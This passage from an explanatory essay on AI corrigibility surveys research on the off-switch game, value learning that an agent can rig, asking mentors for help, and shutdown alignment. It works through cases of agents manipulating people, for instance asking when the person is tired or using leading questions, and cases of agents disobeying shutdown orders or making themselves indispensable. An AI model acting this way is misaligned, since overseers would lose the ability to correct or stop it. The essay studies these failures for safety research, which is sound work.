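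This diagnosis seems right, but accepting it means giving up much of what people wanted from the off switch. Many researchers hoped that corrigibility would let them build a safe agent without first specifying a learning procedure that reaches the right answer given unlimited data. Value uncertainty doesn't remove this requirement, because the agent is safe in the long run only if that procedure is correct. The essay *The shutdown problem* calls the strategy of making agents always do what people want, including shutting down, full alignment. It warns that the strategy might fail and that designers would find it hard to tell whether it had.

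There are still reasons for optimism in the shorter term. An agent may be a long way from learning all it can, and a good enough learning procedure would let people safely use more capable systems in the meantime. Designers could also do most of the learning before they give the agent any power, and inspect the preferences it has inferred. People who switch an agent off may also be able to repair and restart it. If that would achieve 95, instead of the 60 they would achieve without AI, an agent that trusted the repaired version would resist only if it expected to identify the right function with a probability above 0.95.

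### Russell's answer

Alexander sent the post to Russell and Yudkowsky and published their replies. Russell objects that the argument assumes an agent completely certain of a very bad utility function. This could happen only if its prior allowed only for people wanting paperclips in one of three colours. An agent with a broad prior would act cautiously, ask permission and go on observing.

One objection is that designers would still have to specify how the agent learns. Russell replies that this is real progress. Someone who can't work out the square root of a trillion-digit number in their head can still write an algorithm that finds it and prove the algorithm correct. Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves, but says nobody knows such a rule.

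Russell also applies the off-switch game to the option of staying on to learn, where the proposed action is to do nothing and keep observing. If this might do harm, for instance because the agent is blocking a railway line, the agent should ask first. Russell sees no problem with it if it is guaranteed to be harmless.

The formula for Δ, the incentive to ask, shows where the two sides disagree. In the example with three functions, if the action is the whole plan of staying on, learning and then optimising, the agent thinks it is worth 100 − 60 = 40 more than shutting down, whichever of the remaining functions is right. The agent sees no chance of harm, so Δ is zero if people are rational and negative if they might press the switch by mistake. If the agent instead sees a 1% chance that staying on would do people 500 units of harm, because of the railway line, the plan is worth −460 with probability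 0.01. With rational people, Δ is then 4.6, so the agent should ask.

But once it has learned that the line is clear, Δ returns to zero. The agent defers because of harms that its model includes, while Yudkowsky worries about harms that the model leaves out. He also points out that an agent stops exploring well before it is certain, when it no longer expects more evidence to be worth gathering.

The two also differ over small errors. Alexander writes that an agent whose final utility function is only 0.1% different from the true one would still refuse to be switched off. Russell replies that if this means people get at least 99.9% of the utility they could have had, they are probably much better off than they would be by their own efforts. That is true, but his 0.1% measures the loss to people, and a small mistake in the agent's model does not guarantee a small loss. Skalse and Abate showed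 that a tiny error in a model of human behaviour can make the inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one. Yudkowsky expects every learning rule that anyone can now state to end far from human values.

Alexander doesn't pick a winner, but concludes that Russell's argument works unless the agent could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct, in which case Yudkowsky's does. Even a perfect learning rule wouldn't fully satisfy Yudkowsky. It would produce an agent that nobody needs to stop, but if someone had made a mistake in the rule, they couldn't go back and fix it.

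### Choosing when and how to ask

All these agents learn from evidence they don't influence. But an agent that learns by asking also chooses whom to ask, when, and how to phrase the question, and it may be able to predict how each choice affects the answer. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, describes how an agent could exploit this by approaching people when they are tired, using ambiguous words or asking leading questions. It could also choose its examples. Many people would pull a lever to divert a train away from a group and onto one person, but wouldn't push someone in front of the train to save the group. An agent that generalises from a single answer could therefore influence what it learns by choosing which case to ask about.

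Suppose an agent thinks that a hotel is equally likely to be worth 30 or −20 to Alice. In the morning she is rested and always answers correctly. In the evening she is tired, so she still accepts a good hotel but also says yes to a bad one 80% of the time to end the conversation. She therefore says yes with probability 0.5 in the morning and 0.9 in the evening.

The result depends on how the agent interprets her answer:

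- One agent treats a yes as settling that the hotel is worth 30. It expects 0.5 × 30 = 15 if it asks in the morning and 0.9 × 30 = 27 if it asks in the evening, so it waits until she is tired.
- Another agent uses Bayes' rule and knows how tiredness affects her. After a yes in the evening, it gives only a 5/9 probability to the hotel being good. It expects 15 from asking in the morning and 7 from asking in the evening, so it asks in the morning.

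The second agent's figures are the correct ones. The first agent leaves Alice 8 worse off on average by waiting until the evening, even though it asks permission and obeys the answer. It goes wrong because it predicts her answers with one model and interprets them with another. It predicts that she will say yes to some bad hotels, but it treats any hotel she says yes to as good. The second agent behaves as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues hoped an uncertain agent would, because it has nothing to gain from a misleading answer.

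### Motivated value selection

Armstrong calls this way of manipulating one's own learning motivated value selection. In his main example, an agent thinks it equally likely that it should value cakes or deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask which value is right before it acts.

A badly designed agent judges its future actions by its present values. If it asks and hears "cake", it will bake one cake, which it now values at ½. If it hears "death", it will cause three deaths, which it now values at 1.5. Asking is therefore worth 1 on average. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, worth 1.5, so it chooses not to ask. The remedy is to judge each future action by the values the agent will hold when it acts. Asking is then worth (1 + 3)/2 = 2, so the agent asks.

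This remedy isn't enough if the agent can predict the answer. Suppose it already knows that it would hear "cake". If it asks, it will make one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it stays evenly split and can get 1.5 by causing three deaths, so it prefers not to ask. If it could instead make three cakes or cause one death, asking would be worth 3 and not asking 1.5, so it would give up as much as 1.5 to get the answer it already expects.

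An agent that updates its beliefs properly can't be in this position. If it knows what it will believe after an observation, it should believe it already. More generally, the average of its possible future probabilities must equal its present one. Armstrong requires the same of values and calls this conservation of expected ethics. For every candidate utility function $u$ and every action $a$,

$$\mathbb{E}[P_{\text{later}}(u) \mid a] = P_{\text{now}}(u).$$

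The agent can still learn a lot from an answer, but it can't expect to shift its values in a particular direction. The agent that waits until Alice is tired breaks this rule, because it can raise the expected probability that she wants the hotel from 0.5 to 0.9.

An agent that meets this condition may still prefer not to learn which choice is right. Suppose it can make either three of one thing or one of the other, and will find out which is easier before it acts. Without advice, it would make three of the easier thing, which has an even chance of being right, so it expects 1.5. If a reliable source told it that the harder thing is right, it would make one of those, worth 1, so it prefers not to listen. The equation still holds, because cakes and deaths remain equally likely to be right. Armstrong therefore also requires the equation to hold conditional on every fact, including the fact that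 cakes are easy.

An agent that meets the stronger condition has no reason to avoid learning about its values and seeks information only to make better decisions. Armstrong didn't know how to design one and thought the condition might be too strict to be useful. As an alternative, he adapted utility indifference, so that an agent told to change from one utility function to another is compensated and neither gains nor loses from the change. Such an agent doesn't interfere with the change, but it would sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain in what it values now.

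### Learning that an agent can't rig

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, turned these ideas into general definitions for agents that learn a reward function while already acting on it. A learning process assigns probabilities to reward functions $R$ on the basis of the history $h$, which is everything the agent has done and observed. The process is unriggable if the expected reward function is the same whatever policy the agent follows. It is uninfluenceable if the agent is only finding out facts about its environment, which it can't change. Formally, there must be probabilities $P(R \mid \mu)$ that depend only on the environment $\mu$, such that

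$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h).$$

Their main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its goal. Being a banker earns a reward of 10 under the banker function, and being a doctor earns 1 under the doctor function. The same learning rule can have different properties, depending on what the child believes about its parents:

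- If the parents are sure to agree, asking either one reveals a fact that was already settled, so the process is uninfluenceable.
- If their answers are independent and equally likely to be "banker" or "doctor", the child can't favour either career by choosing whom to ask, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the child's choice decides the outcome.
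- If the mother is sure to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child picks its own goal by picking a parent, and the process is riggable.

A riggable process can make an agent act against every goal it might have. Suppose asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under both reward functions. The child still asks her and gets 10 − 1 = 9, because asking the father would leave it with a goal that yields only 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never gives up reward with certainty in this way, whereas every riggable process would lead to such a sacrifice under some relabelling of its reward functions.

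Unriggable processes also have problems. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if its side loses instead. White and black remain equally likely to be the side it wants to win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap. Armstrong and colleagues prove that if the set of possible environments is large enough, any unriggable process has the same expected reward function as some uninfluenceable one. This doesn't solve the problem, because the agent's best behaviour is also the same under both processes, so the chess player would still lose on purpose.

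### The answer a person would have given

Armstrong and colleagues also found a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. If an agent's goal is whatever someone will write in an envelope an hour from now, the agent can choose its own goal by writing the message itself. It can't do this if the goal is what someone would have written had nobody switched the agent on. In general, designers choose a default policy in advance and define the correct reward function as the one the agent would have learned by following that policy.

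They tested this with the career example on a small grid, where the agent learned by trial and error. The money was one square north of the start and the stethoscope one square south. The father was one square away and the mother two, and each step reduced the reward by 0.1. An agent that hadn't asked anyone treated both careers as equally likely to be right. The default policy was to go to the mother, so her answer defined the correct reward.

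| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent | Its own estimate | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent and equally likely | Asks the father because he is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the ordinary agent wastes four steps asking a question whose answer it already knows. In the second, it also knows the answer but avoids asking because hearing it would change its goal. The counterfactual agent does neither, because it acts on what the mother would have said.

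Assistance games have a similar protection. The parameter θ is fixed before the game starts, and an agent that applies Bayes' rule with an accurate model of the person can only learn its value. But real preferences can change during the game. Neth points out that a proposal might change what Alice wants, and that an agent might try to make her preferences easier to satisfy. The agent could do this and still allow her to switch it off.

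An uninfluenceable learning process doesn't stop the agent from manipulating the person for other reasons. If the agent's reward function is fixed from the start as the amount she smiles, nothing it does can affect what it learns, but it still has a reason to drug her. Uninfluenceability also doesn't solve the problem of fully updated deference, because an agent that learns only facts can still finish learning them.

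Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that preventing rigging also conflicts with human control. If people can modify a learning process while it is running, the process is almost certainly riggable, because the agent can influence those people. To rule this out, designers would have to define much of the process rigorously in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". The researchers suggest looking for a process that is almost unriggable but easier to specify and to change later.

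## Repeated rounds, several agents and the cost of asking

An agent that works for someone over months can ask many questions, and each one takes some of her time. But the off-switch game has only one round and no penalty for asking. In the LessWrong post *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave changed these assumptions one at a time to see whether the agent would still let a person stop it.

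### When the game continues after a no

In their version, the agent has two possible actions, *a* and *b*. In each round it can take one of them, propose one, do nothing, or switch itself off, which ends the game. The person can only tell it to switch off, and it decides whether to obey. The total payoff is the sum of the payoffs from each round.

Suppose the game has 100 rounds, and *a* is worth −1 to her and *b* is worth 1. The agent doesn't know either value. It proposes *a*, and she tells it to switch off. If she is rational, *a* is worth no more than 0. In a one-round game the agent would obey, but here 99 rounds remain. If it does nothing for the rest of this round and then proposes *b*, she will say yes, and it can earn 1 in each remaining round, so staying on is worth 99 and switching off is worth 0.

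The agent doesn't need to be confident about *b*. If it sees a 1% chance that *b* is worth 1 and thinks *b* is otherwise harmful, proposing *b* has an expected value of 0.01 × 99 = 0.99, because the agent loses nothing from a refusal. So the optimal agent ignores the order and stays on.

In this example, disobedience makes her better off. This happens because she has only two answers, so "switch off" has to mean both "not that action" and "stop altogether". Freedman and Gleave add a third answer, "wait", which tells the agent to drop the proposal but stay on. A rational person who knows that *b* is good will now say "wait" when the agent proposes *a*. If she says "switch off" instead, nothing else is worth proposing, so the agent has no reason to disobey.

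This repair works only if she never confuses the two answers. Suppose the agent thinks *b* is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1, and she says "switch off" one time in 100 when she should say "wait". After an order to switch off, the probability that *b* is good is 0.005/0.505, or about 1%. Proposing *b* is then worth about 0.98, so the agent stays on again. Since staying on has no downside in this model, any error rate above zero gives the agent a reason to disobey.

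Freedman and Gleave discuss a different source of mistakes, which is that long plans are hard to judge. They turn the repeated game back into a one-round game by having the agent propose a plan for all the rounds, including what it will do after each possible answer. A person might refuse a good plan 10% of the time. She can avoid much of this difficulty by approving only plans in which the agent asks before every action, because she can check for this by reading the plan, and single actions are easier to judge. But a 100-round plan may then require 100 answers from her.

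### The price of a question

Let $c$ be the price of a question, in the same units as utility. It covers the person's time and effort and the delay while the agent waits. Asking is now worth $\mathbb{E}[\pi U] - c$, so the agent should ask if

$$\mathbb{E}[\pi U] - c > \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0), \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \Delta > c.$$

Suppose asking Alice lowers the agent's payoff by 1. The agent should ask about the hotel worth between −40 and 60, where Δ is 8, for a net gain of 7. It should book the hotel worth between −10 and 90 without asking, because Δ is only 0.5. For a uniform belief 100 units wide, the formula from the one-round game gives $\Delta = l^2/200$, where $l$ is the size of the worst possible loss. The agent therefore asks only if $l$ is above about 14, so it books without asking even when it thinks there is a 14% chance that Alice would object.

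Asking is more valuable when the agent can reuse the answer. If Alice faces the choice about the second hotel ten times and her preference stays the same, asking once gains 10 × 0.5 = 5, so it is well worth asking. An agent that expects to work with someone for a long time should therefore ask more at the beginning than it would under the one-round rule, and less later.

If the agent would otherwise act and the person is rational, Δ is the expected harm that her refusals prevent. The rule therefore limits the expected harm of each unasked action to $c$, if the agent's beliefs are right. But that harm can come from a rare disaster. Suppose an action is worth 10 with probability 0.999 and −500 with probability 0.001. Δ is again 0.5, so if $c = 1$ the agent acts without asking. Over 1,000 such actions, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. By the agent's own figures this is the right policy,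 since it expects to lose 500 in disasters and would lose 1,000 by asking every time. If a disaster is really worth −5,000, the agent should have asked every time.

Freedman and Gleave think an agent can ask too often. A household robot that checked with its owner before picking up each mug would be safe but practically useless. They suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. An agent that skips questions about actions it is fairly sure are good, but still switches off when someone explicitly tells it to, would be close to corrigible. An agent that responds to an order by doing nothing until it knows more might be too. They think such behaviour may protect people from the worst outcomes, and they call for a precise definition of it.

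In the comments, they clarified that they were claiming only that some of the disobedience in their examples is of this milder kind, and that it is worth finding out whether that kind is coherent. They weren't claiming that assistance games produce nearly corrigible agents in general. Another commenter, who had co-written a paper on the advantages of assistance games, hadn't counted shutdown among them because optimal agents would tend to avoid it.

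Another objection was to having a person judge single actions. The reply was that this is indeed a problem, and that nobody knows how large a single action should be. "Make paperclips" could be one action, but so could building a paperclip factory or bending one piece of wire. Smaller actions are easier to judge, but the agent has to ask more questions.

One commenter hoped that a nearly corrigible agent would accept criticism and edit itself to become more corrigible, but no example in the post shows this. Also, doing nothing is a good substitute for switching off only if doing nothing is harmless, as it is assumed to be in the 100-round game. Someone who wants to switch an agent off because its code is faulty has less reason to accept an agent that waits for a better moment to propose something.

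### Learning from a mentor

The rule Δ > $c$ requires the agent to estimate how bad its actions could be. In an unfamiliar situation it may have no basis for an estimate, and trying an action to find out may do permanent harm. Suppose one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. If nothing distinguishes them beforehand, no learning method can guarantee a good result. Some theoretical work avoids this problem by giving the agent a mentor who can choose an action for it or show it what to do.

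Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that uses Bayes' rule to learn which model of the world is correct. It keeps just enough of the most probable models for their probabilities to add up to at least β, say 95%. It then chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward across these models is highest.

To decide whether to defer, the agent draws a model of the world and a model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates how well the mentor would do. It defers if the mentor's calculated value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero. The theorems assume that the true world and the mentor's true policy are among the models, and that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum.

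Under these assumptions, the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers approaches zero. It can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth ½, the agent learns to take the better action more than half the time, for any value of β.

The safety result concerns events that have never happened before. If such an event is simple enough to compute, the agent's models include one that predicts everything as well as the true model until the event happens, and then predicts zero reward forever. No evidence gathered before the event can count against this model. If β is high enough, the model stays among those the agent considers, so causing the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent will then do something else or defer.

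Let $w$ be the prior probability of the true model and $r$ the twin's prior probability divided by $w$. The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{r\,w}.$$

The designers don't need to describe the event or even be able to recognise it. Disabling an off switch would count if nobody had done it before. But the required pessimism can be extreme. If $w$ is 0.001 and $r$ is 0.01, a 99% guarantee requires a β of 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter point out that the mentor could act alone for a while first, which would give the agent a much higher starting value of $w$. A sufficiently pessimistic agent also avoids unprecedented events that would be good, unless the mentor causes them first.

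The agent is intractable to compute unless its set of models is very simple. The theorems also hold only in the limit, so they don't give a number of questions after which the agent is as good as its mentor.

### How many questions safety requires

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, obtained such numbers by making different assumptions. Their agent faces a situation in each of $T$ rounds and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it what to do. An action's payoff is the probability that it causes no catastrophe (irreparable harm), given that none has happened yet. The agent's chance of getting through all $T$ rounds without a catastrophe is the product of its payoffs, so even tiny risks matter if it takes them often enough. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in reality people can see whether a catastrophe happened but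 not how likely it was.

The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. The aim is for both the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks to approach zero as the number of rounds, $T$, grows.

To learn anything about situations in which it hasn't asked, the agent must be able to transfer what it learned in similar ones. Plaut and colleagues call their assumption local generalization. Let $\pi^m(x)$ be the mentor's action in situation $x$, and $\mu(x, y)$ the payoff of action $y$ there. For some constant $L$ and all situations $x$ and $x'$,

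$$|\mu(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu(x, \pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\|x - x'\|.$$

Using the mentor's advice from a nearby situation is therefore almost as safe as using the right advice.

This is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the number of questions grows more slowly than $T$, the worst-case regret approaches 1, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. In their construction, each situation is a random number between 0 and 1. They divide this range into many sections, each with its own correct action, so the agent learns nothing about the others by asking in one. A wrong action is only slightly dangerous, but the agent takes one about half the time in every section where it hasn't asked.

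With a million rounds, 10,000 sections and $L = 1$, the average probability that a wrong action causes a catastrophe is 0.000025. An agent that asks 1,000 questions learns the right action in at most a tenth of the sections. It makes about 450,000 mistakes in the rest, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is below 1 in 70,000.

The positive result requires a limit on how complicated the mentor's policy can be. It assumes that the agent knows a class of policies containing the mentor's, and that this class could be learned by ordinary means if no mistake were catastrophic. One sufficient condition is that the class has a finite VC dimension and the situations are not too concentrated in a few places. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the class includes a policy for every way of assigning one of two actions to each situation.

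The agent combines two methods. To keep mistakes rare, it gives each candidate policy a weight, follows one chosen according to the weights, and asks at random moments to update them. To limit the harm from each mistake, it also asks before taking an action unless the mentor took that action in a similar enough earlier situation. Only situations in which the agent asked for this same reason count. If it takes $n$ numbers to describe a situation, the regret shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of questions grows like $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

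That agent only avoids catastrophe, and it could do so by accomplishing nothing if its mentor did too. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to agents that also earn rewards, in worlds where some actions permanently close off states. The paper compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so doing as well as possible inside a trap doesn't make up for falling into it. It proves that an agent with a general guarantee of avoiding catastrophe also earns nearly as much as the mentor. Both the lost reward and the number of questions grow like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$.

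Over a million rounds, leaving out all constants and logarithms, the two growth rates come to the following numbers of questions:

| Numbers needed to describe a situation | 2024 rate | 2025 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 251,000 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 534,000 |
| 100 | 966,000 | 934,000 |

These figures show how weak the guarantee becomes when situations are complicated, though they are not forecasts. An agent that needs 100 numbers to describe its situation would ask almost every time. Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with recorded examples could improve the bounds significantly, since the mentor would no longer have to cover every kind of situation. They also acknowledge that their agent must measure the distance between situations perfectly. This amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

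Unlike the agent in the off-switch game, this one doesn't need a prior over what people want. It asks because a situation is unfamiliar, so an overconfident estimate of an action's value can't stop it from asking. But it is only as safe as its mentor, and the guarantee covers only the help it requests. The model doesn't include an off switch, and the mentor offers help only when asked.

### Two agents and one person

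With several agents, the value of asking also depends on what the others do. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, extended the off-switch game to two agents. Each agent can take one of two actions or ask the person to choose between them. The agents are unsure which of several games they are playing, so they are also unsure what each combination of actions is worth. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. The pair of agents is corrigible if the game has only one Nash equilibrium and both agents ask in it.

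The person plays a fixed strategy. With probability $p$ she picks the action that is best for the agent that asks, and otherwise the worst. She doesn't try to influence the agents, and her error rate is the same whatever is at stake. Dable-Heath and colleagues justify the fixed strategy by arguing that a real person is unlikely to understand an AI system's model of the world well enough to act strategically.

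Their main theorem concerns a defender and an attacker, for example on a computer network. Only the defender can ask, and the person has seen the attacker's move before she answers. Let $M$ be the payoff of the defender's better action against that move, and $m$ the payoff of the worse one. Asking is worth

$$\mathbb{E}[\,pM + (1-p)m\,],$$

and the defender should ask if this exceeds the expected payoff of each action on its own. As in the original game, asking never beats acting if the person answers at random ($p$ = ½), let alone if she always picks the worse action ($p$ = 0).

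Dable-Heath and colleagues conclude that when $p$ is 1, any uncertainty about the relevant payoffs is enough to make the defender ask. But the inequalities in their theorem require each action to have some chance of being the better one, as in the off-switch game. The defender may also ask when it knows the payoffs exactly. Suppose an attack is equally likely to hit either of two servers, and protecting the right one is worth 10. The defender expects 5 if it guesses and 10$p$ if it asks, so it should ask anyone who is right more than half the time.

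Dable-Heath and colleagues also calculated the equilibria when both agents can ask. When the agents share a payoff and neither's best action depends on the other's, both ask over a range of beliefs, as long as the person is rational enough. When the agents might be in a game where their interests conflict, an agent sometimes asks more often as the person becomes less rational. This is probably because, when agents choose at random in equilibrium, each one's probabilities are those that leave the other indifferent, so better answers for one agent needn't make that agent ask more.

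The result for conflicting interests depends on the model assigning payoffs that no combination of actions can produce. In the example, the four possible outcomes give the two agents payoffs of 2 and 3, 3 and 2, 4 and 1, or 1 and 4. But if both agents ask a rational person, the model gives each of them 4, which overstates the benefit of asking. The problem doesn't arise when the agents share a payoff or when only the defender can ask.

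## When the agent knows things the person does not

In the off-switch game, the person knows exactly what the proposed action is worth to her. In practice, an agent that has read a whole codebase or compared hundreds of hotels may know facts about its proposal that would change her decision. She also knows things about her own situation that the agent can't see. Even a perfectly rational person may then refuse a good action or approve a bad one.

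### Obeying, and knowing when to stop

An agent can shut down at the right time by following a person who knows enough to give the right instruction, or by working out for itself when shutting down would be better for her. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines both precisely. In its model, the agent makes a first decision, which may influence what the person sees or thinks. The person then requests shutdown ($H = 0$) or lets the agent continue ($H = 1$). The agent makes a second decision, and the system, including any helper programs the agent has created, either shuts down ($S = 0$) or keeps running.

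Let $i$ be everything the person knows when she decides, $U$ her utility given what the agent will actually do, and $U_{\text{off}}$ her utility if the system shuts down. Carey and Everitt define three properties:

- Obedience means that the agent shuts down if she requests it: $P(S = 0 \mid do(H = 0)) = 1$. The *do* extends this to requests that she wouldn't normally make.
- Vigilance means that she requests shutdown whenever it would be better for her, judging by what she knows: if $\mathbb{E}[U \mid i] < \mathbb{E}[U_{\text{off}} \mid i]$, then $H = 0$.
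- Caution means that shutting the agent down leaves her, on average, no worse off than some neutral level: $\mathbb{E}[U_{\text{off}}] \geq 0$.

An agent is shutdown instructable if it is obedient, is cautious, and ensures that the person is vigilant. Without caution, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. For example, if it had taken over a hospital's ventilators, even a vigilant person would never switch it off.

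A shutdown instructable agent always benefits the person. Whenever shutdown looks better to her, she requests it and gets it, and otherwise she expects to do at least as well with the agent running. Therefore $\mathbb{E}[U] \geq \mathbb{E}[U_{\text{off}}] \geq 0$. She doesn't need to know much for this to hold, because someone who always requests shutdown also counts as vigilant. But the more she knows about the agent's plans, the less often she has to interrupt it to stay safe.

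Shutdown alignment leaves out her request altogether. An agent is shutdown aligned if, for every $i$ that can occur,

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid i] < \mathbb{E}[U_{\text{off}} \mid i] \;\Rightarrow\; P(S = 0 \mid i) = 1.$$

Every shutdown instructable agent is shutdown aligned, but a shutdown aligned agent may be disobedient. Carey and Everitt give the example of a chatbot whose users may or may not want to keep talking. The chatbot manipulates users into requesting the opposite of what they want, then disobeys them. It is shutdown aligned because it stops for exactly the users who want to stop talking. But a user who only wanted it to follow her instructions would get an expected utility of −1, compared with 0 if it shut down.

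Carey and Everitt also prove a partial converse. A shutdown aligned agent will ensure that the person is vigilant and obey the requests it receives if it is cautious, controls its own shutdown, doesn't shut down every time, and is uncertain enough about her values. It is uncertain enough if it sees some chance that shutdown is better for her whenever she might request shutdown or fail to be vigilant.

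### Four conditions for an assistance-game agent

An assistance-game agent maximises the person's expected utility. Carey and Everitt prove that it is shutdown aligned if

1. it knows her values by the time it makes its second decision;
2. that decision determines whether the system shuts down;
3. she never requests shutdown when carrying on would be better for her;
4. it knows everything she has observed.

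Suppose the agent is a robot lawnmower, and its owner sees a hedgehog in the grass from her window. The mower needs to know her values, because otherwise it may wrongly decide that the lawn matters more than the hedgehog. It also needs control over shutdown, because if it has sent out a second mower that ignores its commands, stopping itself won't save the hedgehog. And if the hedgehog is behind it, the mower may keep going when she can see that it should stop. To be shutdown aligned without relying on her request, it has to know what she has seen.

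The remaining condition is that she never makes a needless request. A request then proves that stopping is at least as good for her as carrying on, which gives the agent a reason to obey. If she mistakes a pine cone for a hedgehog and tells the mower to stop, a mower that can tell the difference carries on. It has disobeyed her, but it is still shutdown aligned by the definition above, because a mower that stops for hedgehogs and not for pine cones serves her at least as well as one that is off. The definition therefore doesn't require this condition, although Carey and Everitt use it in their proof. An agent that meets the other three conditions never carries on when it expects stopping to be better for her.

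These conditions are almost the opposite of those in the off-switch game. An agent that knows the person's values and everything she has seen learns nothing from her request and doesn't need to ask. It also lacks the uncertainty that would make an aligned agent obedient. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that the assumptions behind both results hold only in limited circumstances.

They also give an example in which the agent is wrong about how the person communicates. She prefers one of three options, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and reports which. The agent can manipulate her first, and the payoffs are slightly higher if it does. Suppose it believes that manipulation shifts her report up by one place, with 2 becoming 0. It then manipulates her and shifts the report back, and if its belief is right, the expected utility is above 2/3. But if she reports the truth even when manipulated, the agent always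 picks the wrong option, and her expected utility is −2/3, which is worse than shutting down. An agent that leaves her alone and follows her report gets 2/3 in either case.

### An off-switch game with private information on both sides

Usually the person and the agent each know something the other doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) study this case, assuming that the person is perfectly rational and that asking carries no penalty. A state of the world is drawn at random, and the person and the agent each observe part of it. The two then play the off-switch game, with a shared payoff that depends on the state and on whether the action goes ahead. Garber and colleagues look for the pair of policies, one for each side, with the highest expected payoff.

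In the paper's main example, a person wants to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The agent has code written for one of the two versions, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0.

| | Legacy code (for 1.0) | Modern code (for 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

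Modern code crashes the older system, whereas legacy code merely fails to delete the files on the newer one.

Suppose the agent always asks. The person can't tell which code she is approving. With version 1.0, she expects a payoff of (3 − 5)/2 = −1 and says no. With version 2.0, she expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 and says yes. The expected payoff across both versions is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

Now suppose the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person gives the same answers as before, and the expected payoff is

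$$\frac{3 - 1 + 5}{4} = \frac{7}{4}.$$

This is the best they can do. All of the improvement comes from the payoff of 3 for running legacy code on version 1.0. She would have refused this because the code might have been modern.

The incentive to ask, Δ, gives the same result. For modern code, a no means she has version 1.0, where the code would lose 5, and a yes means she has version 2.0, where it would gain 5, so Δ is 2.5. For legacy code, a no means she has the version on which the code works, and a yes means she has the one on which it fails, so her answers mislead the agent even though they are rational given what she knows. Asking is worth −0.5 and acting is worth 1, so Δ is −1.5.

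### When one side can decide alone

The conflict disappears if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows. Garber and colleagues call the agent's observations redundant if they add nothing about the state beyond what the person's observations already reveal. They prove that in this case there is a best pair of policies in which the agent always asks. If the person's observations are redundant instead, there is a best pair in which the agent never asks.

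This is because the better-informed side can make any choice the two could have made together, and the other side can never catch a mistake that the better-informed side missed. Neither side has to know the full state for this to hold. In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything the agent knows, as well as her own preferences, so the agent can leave the decision to her. It can also do so when she is unsure of the outcome, provided it has no useful information that she lacks.

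It also matters who knows what. In another of their examples, there are two random digits, each 1 or 2. The person sees one and the agent sees the other. The action is worth 2 if the digits differ and −1 if they match. The best average payoff the two can achieve is ¾. If the agent saw nothing and the person saw only whether the digits differed, she could decide perfectly, and the average payoff would be 1. Together they would know less about the digits, but she would know what the decision depends on.

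### Better information can mean fewer questions

Garber and colleagues found that an agent does not always ask a person more often when that person is better informed. Their counterexample adds a version 1.1. The code is now either type A or type B, and all the combinations are again equally likely.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

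If the person sees only the first digit of her version number, she can't tell 1.0 from 1.1. With either version, she expects a payoff of −¾ from running the code, so she says no. She says yes if she has version 2.0. The agent does best by asking about both types of code, which gives an expected payoff of (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

If she sees the full number, she says no on 1.0 and yes on 1.1 and 2.0. The agent still asks about type B, because she now refuses it exactly when it would lose 5. It runs type A without asking, since she would block it on 1.0, where it is worth 1, and allow it on 1.1, where it loses 2. The code now runs in every case except the one worth −5, and the payoff is

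$$\frac{1 - 2 + 3 + 3 + 3}{6} = \frac{4}{3}.$$

If the agent had kept asking about everything, the payoff would have risen only to 7/6. Half of the ⅓ gain therefore comes from her better answers and half from the agent's decision to stop asking about type A.

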